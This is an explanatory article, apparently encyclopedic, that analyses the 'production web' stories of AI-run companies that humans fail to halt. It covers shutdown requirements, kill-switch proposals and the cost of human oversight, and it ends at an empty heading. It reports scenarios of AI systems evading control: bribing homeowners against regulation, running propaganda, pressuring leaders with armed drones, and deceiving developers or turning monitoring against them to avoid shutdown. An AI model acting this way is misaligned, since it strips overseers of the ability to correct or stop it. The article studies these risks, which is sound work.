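# Why people fail to halt an economy of AI-run companies in multipolar failure stories

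## How the production web stories end with no one able to stop the companies

The production web is a scenario in the study of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). In it, AI and machines run a network of companies that trade with one another and can keep operating without human input. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the scenario in 2021 and again in 2023 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The versions differ in detail, but in both the companies make people richer for some years before their activity drifts away from human needs. By the time everybody agrees that this has happened, nobody can stop them. The story has no villain, and no machine seizes power on a particular day. It therefore depends heavily on its explanation of why a world with voters, courts and armies lets the process run to the end.

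In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) sets the production web story in a "multipolar" future, where there are many powerful AI systems or owners of AI and none has overall control. In a "unipolar" future, a single power dominates. Critch gives four versions of the story. Three unfold over years and the last over months.

### The slow versions of 2021

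Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels among them. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that are slower to automate begin to fall behind, which pushes them to catch up.

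The most automated companies also make deals the fastest, and they begin to trade among themselves. Critch places them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and "precision manufacturing", a new kind of company whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together they can supply everything the group needs to maintain itself and grow. One of the companies adapts the management assistant to write software, including upgrades to the assistant. Within a few years most of the human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

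Next, people lose the ability to oversee the companies. Each company aims, roughly, to maximize production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a large network of numerical parameters that nobody can read, tuned for good business results early in the software boom. Because banks with human managers are too slow for them, the companies switch to their own digital currencies, and the paper trail disappears. Regulators audit the companies to find out how they produce so much so cheaply, but learn little. Even the board members, "concerned and overwhelmed", cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts cannot help either, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges companies mainly by their effect on buyers, especially through prices, and these companies sell a wealth of goods for very little.

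People eventually become collectively certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they cannot stop the companies, whose facilities are everywhere, are well defended, and supply most of what people live on. The companies no longer need to keep anyone content, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

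In version 1b engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and little else changes. Version 1c is more relevant to the failure to stop the companies because governments act in it. Banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of payments, and governments demand regular, detailed reports from the companies and their banks on what they spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies. These countries' output and export earnings boom, their citizens get more goods, and the stricter countries either relax their own rules or become insignificant. Some people appeal to officials to shut the production web down and return to a human-centered economy. The officials find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive, so the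 story ends as before. Critch does not say whether the reports were any good. Still, the change of plot suggests that the loss of the paper trail in version 1a is not essential to the story, since regulators who have the power to demand the information, and use it, also fail.

Critch varies the plot to illustrate a robust agent-agnostic process, his term for one that keeps going whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is also agnostic about who fills which role, since different people lead at different points and the group still arrives. In the production web, the corresponding process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch likens it to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps correcting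 a system back onto its course, because faster ways of producing spread and slower ones, including people, drop out. Managers may be replaced before or after engineers, and banks may lose out to automated rivals or automate themselves.

Critch thinks that measures aimed at a particular AI system or company, such as shutting it down or reforming it, will not be enough to stop the production web. They might even be harder than changing the structure around that system or company, just as it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group of friends to eat elsewhere than to get one friend to leave the group. He thinks the problems are tractable, though he does not argue for this in the post, and he names two kinds of remedy. One is AI systems and other actors with strong preferences against marginalizing humans. The other is an economy with less competitive pressure and more cooperative ways for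 companies to deal with one another. He also thinks some processes like the production web are good for society.

### The version of 2023

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts possible harms by accountability, based on whether a unified group created the technology, foresaw the harm, and intended it. The first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harms with no one primarily to blame. The production web illustrates this category as Story 1b, which is a different text from version 1b of 2021.

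Story 1b spends longer on the good years. Productivity soars, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. A few companies insist that human workers must remain integral, but they fail because they cannot match their automated competitors' prices. Eventually, almost every company either closes or automates fully. The companies' objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders, so they start out less alien than the 2021 story's "maximizing production." Story 1b drops the digital currencies and the antitrust test, but auditors still find no records that a human can follow.

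In Critch and Russell's story, the production web turns from helpful to harmful so gradually that people hardly notice, which makes it difficult to start collective action against it. Later the change is irreversible. In their analysis after the story, AI first spread while it was useful to its users. People then handed over control bit by bit, because competition rewarded companies that worked faster internally and preferred equally fast trading partners. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow the process or shut it down. Once the loop had closed, the companies had no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

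This ending differs from the 2021 one. Humanity is still "unable to stop them from operating", yet a few lines later it has to decide when and how to physically stop the web. At best, people organize a shutdown and endure decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or perish before they have mounted a defense. The two statements are consistent only if "unable" means that a shutdown is possible but would cause terrible harm, and nobody can get agreement to accept that harm. This claim is weaker and more believable than saying a shutdown is physically impossible.

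In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) retell the story and fill in steps that Critch and Russell left out. A chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions takes hours over deals that her competitors close in minutes, and her shareholders revolt. When governments pass laws that require human oversight, the companies announce plans to relocate or become online organizations with no legal home. Countries sign agreements to slow automation, but each stands to gain by cheating.

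Parts of the story are older than 2021. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, described robot companies with robot workers and robot owners, trading in loops that serve no human purpose. In his smallest example, a steel company and a mining-robot company trade steel for robots. He doubted that such loops would form except by accident, since the first companies have to sell to people, and he did not expect the future to look like this. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described institutions that use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported safety, until the measures no longer reflect what people want. There may be no single moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano attributed this to a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of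 building AI that tries to do what whoever it works for wants.

### Eight premises

Any explanation of the failure has to cover two periods. While the production web is forming, people don't stop the companies or bring them back under human direction, even though they could do so without intolerable harm. By the time the web is complete, they want to but no longer can. In the list below, the first six premises mostly concern the earlier period and the last two the later one. Critch never presents his explanation as a list of premises, and the wording of each one condenses material from several texts.

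1. A company that keeps people in charge falls behind. Every version has this premise, and the rest of the story depends on it. In Critch's 2021 post companies that automate slowly lose ground; in Critch and Russell's story they go out of business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the claim about supervision specifically: companies that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Gradual disempowerment is their name for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

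2. The companies' own AI does not warn people or restrain the companies. None of the production web texts states this outright, but the plot needs it. Board members in the 2021 versions wonder what their companies are really doing, and the software that runs those companies never tells them. The nearest thing to a reason is the description of the software's objectives as opaque and tuned for business results, which is why some early readers objected that the stories simply assume misaligned AI.

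3. Prosperity hides the danger. This comes from the 2021 post, where cheap goods make it hard to show that anyone has suffered harm, and Story 1b strengthens it with rising living standards and a turning point that nobody notices. Kulveit and colleagues add that growth in output could mask a shift of economic power away from people even while people are still getting richer in absolute terms.

4. No one has to answer for the outcome. The 2021 post supplies the legal half: no case for liability succeeds. The broader idea, that responsibility lies so thinly across so many parties that none of them is the one to stop, is the organizing principle of the 2023 taxonomy's first category. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took over a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the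 damage afterwards. The two researchers warn that this might not always be possible with more powerful and more widespread AI.

5. Governments cannot keep up with the companies, or the companies win them over, or they stop answering to their citizens. The slow versions of 2021 contain only the first of these failures. The last is the work of Kulveit and colleagues, who reason that a state living mainly on taxes on AI profits, and no longer on its citizens' labor, has little incentive to keep those citizens represented.

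6. Strict countries lose to lax ones. Version 1c is the source. Christiano had already written in 2019 that states which put on the brakes would rapidly fall behind, militarily as well as economically. Grey and Segerie make the companies active in the process, since theirs threaten to leave, and they add the failed treaties. Version 1a manages without this premise altogether.

7. People depend on what the companies make. This is in every version. Critch and Russell offer a comparison from biology: some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up bound to protect the trees. In Grey and Segerie's retelling the dependence reaches beyond food, water and electricity to the legal and political systems, which have become unmanageable without AI to gather and present information.

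8. The companies can defend their plants. The facilities are "well-defended" in version 1a, and in version 1c a shutdown would mean civil war. Story 1b softens the word to "secure" and keeps armed conflict as the worst case. This is the thinnest of the eight. No slow version explains who guards the plants, with what weapons, or why the police and the army stood by while the guards took up their posts. Only the fast version of 2021 goes into it at all, and there the companies contract for fortified sites before people have organized any opposition.

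The slow versions from 2021, 1a and 1c, surprisingly leave out lobbying and regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. Their regulators seem honest but act too slowly. Both of Critch's forerunners included regulatory capture. Alexander expected ascended corporations to slip through regulation or take over the regulators, and Christiano listed "capturing regulators" among the things that the pursuit of profit eventually comes to mean.

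In the fast version, which Critch calls a "flash economy", software agents set up to make deals in a digital currency grow rich enough within a year to build thousands of free houses. Many existing homeowners receive cars, yachts and sometimes new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition", and news sites the agents control give the public a flattering account of events. Armed drones visit some heads of nuclear-armed states to pressure them to agree to a disarmament deal.

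Two years later, in the discussion that leads up to Story 1b, Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry with oil and tobacco. They write that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries. The same was true of tobacco for many years, and an AI industry could do this faster. Story 1b itself doesn't include such interference, but Kulveit and colleagues make it part of their explanation in 2025. They describe companies with a growing share of economic power using some of it to shape policy and public opinion in favor of replacing people with AI. The new policies then give the companies more power.

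The remedy depends on which of these accounts is right. A government that has merely fallen behind could catch up, for instance by using auditing software that works as fast as the companies it audits. But a government that the companies have won over might not use that software.

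## What a halt would require

A government that has fallen behind the companies and one that they have won over both fail to order a halt. A halt is a deliberate act by people that stops automated companies (companies in which AI and machines make the decisions and do the work) or brings them back under human direction. A crash or a bankruptcy is not a halt because nobody chose it, and a takeover by a rival's software is not a halt because people did not carry it out. A company can keep operating after a halt. For example, a mine whose robots keep digging has undergone a halt if people once again review its important decisions and can reverse them before they take effect.

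AI policy researchers often use "halt" to mean stopping dangerous AI activities, rather than stopping an economy of AI-run companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment, lasting years or even decades. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for imposing such a moratorium on demand. The Off Switch applies to AI systems rather than companies. Once a production web is running, a ban on training new models would leave the companies working with the models they already had. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once dangerous systems exist, inference (the running of finished models) has to be controlled, and controls on training matter less.

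### Who could order one

A halt can happen at four scales. In a company halt, one board takes decisions back from the software. The directors can order it, shareholders can replace directors who refuse, and a court can put a company that breaks the law under an outside administrator. This kind of halt is the easiest to start because nobody else has to agree, but it is also the easiest to undermine because customers can switch to a competitor that has not halted.

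A sector halt puts a whole industry under one rule, for example that a person must approve every loan above a certain size. A regulator can impose the rule under existing powers, or a legislature can pass a new law. Domestic competitors then have the same disadvantage, but foreign ones do not.

In a national halt, a country suspends or takes over all its automated companies. The legislature can order this by statute, or the executive can order it under emergency powers, and the police and armed forces can act if the companies resist. The nearest real event was much smaller. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026)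 summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power of this sort but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The episode is good evidence that an executive can stop one company's product, but poor evidence about whether it could stop companies that ignored the order.

A joint halt involves many countries. Barnett and Scher suggest that the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could have authority over their Off Switch, and either could in principle also order a halt to AI-run companies.

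Those with the authority to order a shutdown often cannot carry it out themselves. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control over a shutdown mechanism, and notes that this party may not be the AI's developer or owner. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) includes among the possible actors the developer, the cloud provider, the data center operator, network carriers and the electric utility. It concludes that US officials could not currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully, and that if private firms refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

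Lawmakers have begun to propose clearer powers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. The order would take effect at once and the courts would review it afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California has no such power today. In Congress, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the homeland security secretary, together with other agencies, order an intervention, while Senator John Kennedy's would leave the kill switch mainly with developers. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), in the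 Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, identifies a drawback in each: the first bill would give the state great power over private companies, and the second would entrust the last safeguard to firms that are racing one another.

These powers suit an emergency that begins on a particular day. Under the Californian proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. If a production web became harmful over many years, officials might never have evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. A serious risk of losing control would also be hard to establish in an economy of thousands of companies whose models each do roughly what their makers intended.

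### Four requirements and the premises that block them

For a halt of any size to succeed, four things must be true at once. People must notice that the companies are slipping out of human direction or have stopped serving human needs. Enough of them must agree on a halt. They must be able to withstand the losses it causes. And they must be able to enforce it against companies that refuse.

The agreement needed for a halt depends on its size. It may take a majority of one board or a dozen governments, but the support of most people is never enough by itself. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a Politico poll that found six in ten US adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half want its development paused. In the same month, September 2026, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an emergency-button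 bill, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The poll asked about AI development, not about companies run by AI, so support for halting the companies could be higher or lower.

The table matches each of the eight premises with the requirement it mainly blocks.

| Premise | Requirement it mainly blocks | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind | Bearing the cost | Whoever stops first loses business to those who carry on |
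| 2. The companies' AI does not warn people | Noticing | Owners hear nothing from the system that knows most |
| 3. Prosperity hides the danger | Noticing | Rising incomes look like proof that all is well |
| 4. No one has to answer for the outcome | Agreeing | Nobody has the duty to propose a halt |
| 5. Governments are slow, captured or indifferent to citizens | Agreeing | Those who could give the order do not want to, or decide too late |
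| 6. Strict countries lose to lax ones | Agreeing | Each government waits for the others |
| 7. People depend on the companies' goods | Bearing the cost | Stopping the companies stops the supplies |
| 8. The companies can defend their plants | Enforcing | The order has no effect on the ground |

Some premises of these stories block more than one requirement for a halt. A slow government may also fail to notice that a halt is needed, which is one reason the Californian panel wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Rivalry between countries weakens enforcement, because a company can move to a country that will not enforce the order.

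Opinions differ on which requirement is hardest to meet. Barnett and Scher think the hardest part of building an Off Switch is getting key decision makers to support it, partly because people often interpret the same evidence of danger differently. In the discussion under Critch's 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so political support would be less of a bottleneck than agreement that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it. That is plausible for the end of the story, but earlier on the same powerful people own shares in the companies and do not yet face an extinction threat.

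### Why refuting one premise may not be enough

Since all four requirements must hold together, a single failure prevents the halt. Suppose each requirement independently has a 70% chance of holding in any one attempt. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If critics refuted both premises about noticing so thoroughly that noticing became certain, the chance would rise to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a halt would still fail about two times in three. If enforcement had only a 5% chance of holding and the other requirements stayed at 70%, making noticing certain would raise the chance of a halt from about 1.7% to about 2.5%.

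Refuting one premise of these stories usually does not show that a requirement for a halt would be met, because another premise may block the same requirement. For example, even if the companies' AI warned the owners, they might ignore the warning because their dividends were good.

A single attempt with a 24% chance of success would probably fail, as the stories predict, but people can try more than once. If they make five independent attempts with the same odds, the chance that all five fail is about 25% (0.76⁵), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. A process that takes decades leaves room for far more than five attempts, so anyone who believes the stories has to explain why the attempts would keep failing.

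The obvious explanation is that the attempts fail for the same reason. If each requirement still has a 70% chance of being met, but either everyone notices or nobody does, the chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds falls from 75% to about 61%, and further attempts can never raise it above 70%. If agreement also succeeds or fails for all the attempts together, the chance is about 47%. If all four requirements do, the chance is 24%, the same as for a single attempt.

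Critch's robust agent-agnostic process amounts to a claim that attempts to halt fail from a common cause, which is competitive pressure. It acts on every board and every government that tries to stop, and it does not weaken because an earlier attempt failed. Colgan and colleagues describe a different common cause for a single escaped AI system. They list four ways in which the ordinary means of stopping it can fail: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people involved, so it would be no coincidence if they occurred together. They call this "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". The slow production web stories contain no such scheming, so they have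 to explain the failure to halt through competition and dependence.

Dropping the independence assumption also raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A disaster would make people notice the danger, agree to act and become more willing to accept the losses, all in the same week. If the four requirements always held or failed together, one attempt would succeed 70% of the time instead of 24%. Barnett and Scher discuss such "warning shots", including a small-scale disaster or an AI system's failed attempt to do something its makers did not want, and warn that they can prompt a serious halt only if humanity survives them. The slow stories assume without argument that no warning shot comes before the end, which is a lot to assume about a world with thousands of automated companies.

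The 75% figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. If five boards each make one attempt, a single success returns one company to human direction and leaves the web of AI-run companies in place. The calculation should include only attempts large enough to change the outcome, and there will be fewer of those.

### Three periods

The chances of halting the web of AI-run companies change over three periods as it grows. People could still stop it without intolerable harm in the first two, but not in the third, which begins when the web is complete.

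At first the companies still rely on human staff, on customers with wages to spend, and on banks and officials who can refuse them. A halt at this stage would cause little disruption, and a single board can enforce one on its own company. But people would first have to notice the danger and agree to act, and they haven't. Goods are getting cheaper and nothing has gone wrong, so anyone who proposes a halt has to argue from a forecast.

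Then companies and people need each other. The companies supply much of what people live on, but still lack something that only people provide, such as a specialized part, a building permit or a court to enforce their contracts, so either side can hurt the other. The evidence of drift is stronger and more widely accepted than before, but a halt costs more and would hurt a growing share of the public. Halting a single company now achieves very little, because automated rivals are ready to take over its customers. A halt has to cover at least a whole sector to be useful.

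By the end of these stories, people have noticed the danger and agree about it, but the companies no longer depend on humans, so strikes, boycotts and withheld permits don't affect them. The remaining options are force and control over a physical input such as electricity, and using either may cause famine.

Over time, then, people find it easier to notice the problem and agree on a halt, but harder to endure and enforce one. The best opportunity for a halt is probably during the period of mutual need. The stories hold up only if that period is short or the evidence that emerges during it persuades too few of the people who can act.

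In the 2024 discussion, Critch put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to advanced AI, in a way that leads to extinction, at 50%, on top of a 35% chance of losing control of one of the first such systems. He thought that in the gradual case extinction would most likely become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last survivors would die between 2040 and 2050. This would most likely happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. These are personal estimates, and he did not explain in the discussion how he reached them. His remedy is to sustain the power of industries that care for people, such as health care, where people still have influence as the final consumers. This would in effect prolong the period of mutual need.

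### The problem of acting together

Critch and Russell write that once the companies no longer need people, deciding when and how to stop them is "a difficult collective action problem". In such a problem, the members of a group would all be better off if they acted together, but each has reason not to act alone.

In another invented example, ten countries each host part of the web of AI-run companies. A country that stops its own part loses 30 units of output. Each part left running does 10 units of harm to every country, including its host. If all ten stop, each loses 30 units and avoids 100. But a country's own decision to stop spares it only 10 units of harm, so it is 20 units better off carrying on, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore carry on, and each suffers 100 units of harm.

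The decades of hardship in Critch and Russell's best case correspond to the 30 units. If each country lost only 5 units by halting, every country would stop without waiting for the others, and there would be no collective action problem. The loss may be about that small in the first period, when nobody yet sees the need to halt.

The incentives may also change at the very end. If one country's companies alone could use up the water and oxygen that everyone needs, a country that kept its companies running would die with the rest, so it would want to stop once all the others had. Each country would still need to trust the others, because if even one secretly carried on, those that stopped would suffer the hardship of a shutdown and die anyway. Inspections and a common date could solve that problem. But countries that all wanted a shutdown could still disagree about the date and method, since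 each choice would spare some of them more than others, and the damage would continue while they argued.

Barnett and Scher discuss one way to begin, in which the United States would halt its own AI development while it is ahead and use the time to negotiate a wider halt. Because stopping would be a sacrifice, it would show other governments that the United States takes the danger seriously. If the American lead were small or nonexistent, China would have to stop at the same time. Their plan is for AI development, which a leading country can pause for a while and still be ahead. But a country that stopped its automated companies would immediately lose their output, however large its lead.

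## Whether companies with humans in charge can survive the competition

Keeping people in charge of a company is a milder step than stopping it, but according to the first premise of the production web stories, even this makes the company lose ground to competitors. A human-overseen company uses AI, but people can still review and reverse its important decisions. If such companies can survive, people could keep control without giving up much, and the other seven premises would matter much less.

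### How competition wears away review

Automated companies in the stories close deals faster, and their preference for equally fast partners adds to the penalty for keeping human review. An automated supplier has to keep stock and credit available while a customer's managers decide, so it will charge for the wait or sell to someone faster. This part of the penalty grows as more companies automate, because a slow customer can avoid automated suppliers if they are one in ten but not if they are nine in ten. A review that costs little today could therefore become expensive even if it takes no longer.

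In the stories, boards respond by reviewing less. Grey and Segerie point out that a company can become fully automated without anyone planning it, as each department in turn looks for efficiencies.

Critch described the board's choice in the discussion under his 2021 post. At first the directors correct the course of the company's automated chief executive at regular check-ins. They come to find these meetings slow and bureaucratic, and increasingly tell it to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead because other boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none gains by doing so alone, and Critch cited antitrust law as one reason they do not agree to slow down together. Christiano thought that such a chief executive was misaligned to begin with, but one can assess the competitive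 argument without settling that.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can finish it in a couple of days, a company can do many of them, and the chief executive starts out only slightly off course. If it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, few companies will bother. The participant guessed that Critch expects check-ins to stay easy but expects competition to make even easy ones too slow.

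A board can also review some decisions and skip others. Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchases a day and a manager's review delays each one by four hours. Reviewing all of them adds 4,000 hours of waiting, and reviewing the ten largest adds 40. So a company can keep much of its speed under human oversight if the important decisions are few and easy to recognize. The production web stories are hardest to rule out when those decisions are many and hard to recognize, since a company can gradually change a great deal through thousands of small purchases that no director would have thought worth a meeting.

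Company law may not stop directors from dropping human review. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, a legal paper from 2026, argues that once autonomous tools outperform human specialists, directors could probably fulfill their duties without further human checking. Directors would need to do less oversight as machines became better at more tasks, including monitoring. This argument depends on how capable the machines are, whereas the boards in Critch's story respond to what their rivals do. Directors who dropped their reviews while people were still better at catching errors might well be in breach of their duties.

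### Christiano's sum

Christiano's main objection to the premise was that caring for people uses too few resources to matter for an enormously long time, even though rivals would reinvest those resources. In his example, the average saver sets aside 99% of income and one owner sets aside only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

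The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving, because the owner's wealth then grows at 95/99, or about 96%, of the general rate. When the economy grows by a factor G, wealth growing at a fraction r of the general rate grows by a factor G^r, so the owner keeps G^(r−1) of the original share. With G at 10,000 and r at 95/99, that is about 69%. Christiano's argument is therefore somewhat stronger than he made it. It weakens as the penalty grows, and the same formula can be used to calculate how quickly.

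| Growth rate compared with rivals | Share kept after the economy grows 10-fold | Share kept after it grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 91% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% |

At 3% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes almost 80 years, so even a company in the 70% row would have decades to react. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, the company would have far less time.

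Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He worried about the early years, when he thought organizations that ignore human values could pull ahead through advantages too small to alarm a regulator but large once accumulated. When Christiano asked where the advantage came from, Critch answered that people who want influence will find it easiest to copy or invest in organizations that pursue only influence. Christiano accepted that this would help such organizations once they were ahead, but said it did not explain how they got ahead. Another reader complained that Critch's stories assume a ruthlessly efficient economy, even though large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object to what they do.

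The two men were partly talking about different costs. Christiano's owner can hold shares in the same automated companies as everyone else and spend more of the dividends. A company overseen by humans pays for its reviews before there are any dividends. Suppose every company in a market sells its product for 100 and spends 90 to make it, leaving 10 to reinvest. If reviews add 3 to one company's costs, it has only 7 left and grows at 70% of its rivals' rate. A rise in costs of about 3% has put it in the third row of the table. So it could be cheap to look after people but expensive to keep them in the decisions. But if the reviews prevent mistakes that would have cost the company 3, there is no penalty.

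### What review costs in software companies

Software is a good place to estimate the penalty, because programmers use AI heavily and there are records of who checked what. Programmers propose each change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before merging it into the code.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues as a baseline. Their more cautious estimate attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

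The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that got a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. To keep its old standards at the new volume, the company would have needed people to review about 31% more pull requests than they did, and to comment on about 86% more.

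Two common signs of poor quality did not get worse. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company had many new projects, a public target and an unlimited budget for AI tools. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

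The case supports part of the competition mechanism. Human review became thinner within months of the company setting a speed target, and the company's measure of success did not reflect the change. But the pressure came from the company's own target. The study also did not compare the company with a competitor that had kept its reviewers, so it does not directly measure what such a competitor would have lost.

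The disadvantage of keeping people involved looks smaller when output is measured in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, which are bundles of related changes. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. The study also found more new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

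Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to stages that people still carry out, such as checking and launching. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if the finished product depends equally on both, doubling AI's part raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of it raises output by only about 26%. Doubling the human part as well doubles output.

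This partly supports both sides. As long as every company needs people for the later stages, a company that keeps them there is at no disadvantage, and rivals that produce more code than their staff can handle gain relatively little. But needing people there also gives each company a strong reason to automate those stages, and the first to do so would gain a lot at once. The disadvantage of human oversight could therefore stay small for years and then grow suddenly.

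*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when machines carry out work almost for free, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify that work. It says that having AI check AI produces false confidence, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. If so, companies that replaced human reviewers are accumulating errors they cannot see, and companies that kept human oversight will end up with the better product. The flat rate of reversed changes in He and colleagues' study is only weak evidence against this, because people don't reverse errors they haven't noticed.

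Human review has also declined at the companies that build AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which under its definition means that a person still supervises and approves the results but need not understand them.

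This suggests that competition can weaken human oversight without putting companies out of business. In Critch and Russell's story, the companies that insist on human workers fail. The software companies in these studies stayed in business and kept their reviewers, but had them look at less, and people were still formally in charge.

### Companies with no staff

Economists have begun to model competition between human companies and companies staffed entirely by AI. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg distinguish competence, which raises every worker's output, from coordination, which determines how well a company copes with growth.

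In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that a low score drags down. Each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 3 on both would beat either specialist working alone, but a company of its copies would still produce less per worker than the mixed team if both coordinated equally well.

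In the example, output per worker is highest when a company has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers, where c is the average coordination score. The best size is 6 workers at the specialists' score of 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Once the score reaches 1, there is no best size, because every added worker makes the others more productive. At that threshold, the model shifts abruptly towards very large companies staffed mostly by AI. Human jobs disappear gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed companies, but they can disappear suddenly when AI companies outcompete human ones.

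Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios, not forecasts, and call it an empirical question whether AI will cross the threshold. They cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, though those systems are now old. If the threshold is real, the survival of human companies today is weak evidence that they would survive after AI crossed it.

However, their model concerns who does the work, and a company with no human staff can still have a human board. Their example treats coordination as an average, so adding five people to a company of 10,000 AI agents would hardly change its output. That holds if the five are supervisors who check samples of the work and step in occasionally, but not if all 10,000 agents have to wait for a director's approval, which the formula does not represent.

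### What the AI developers did

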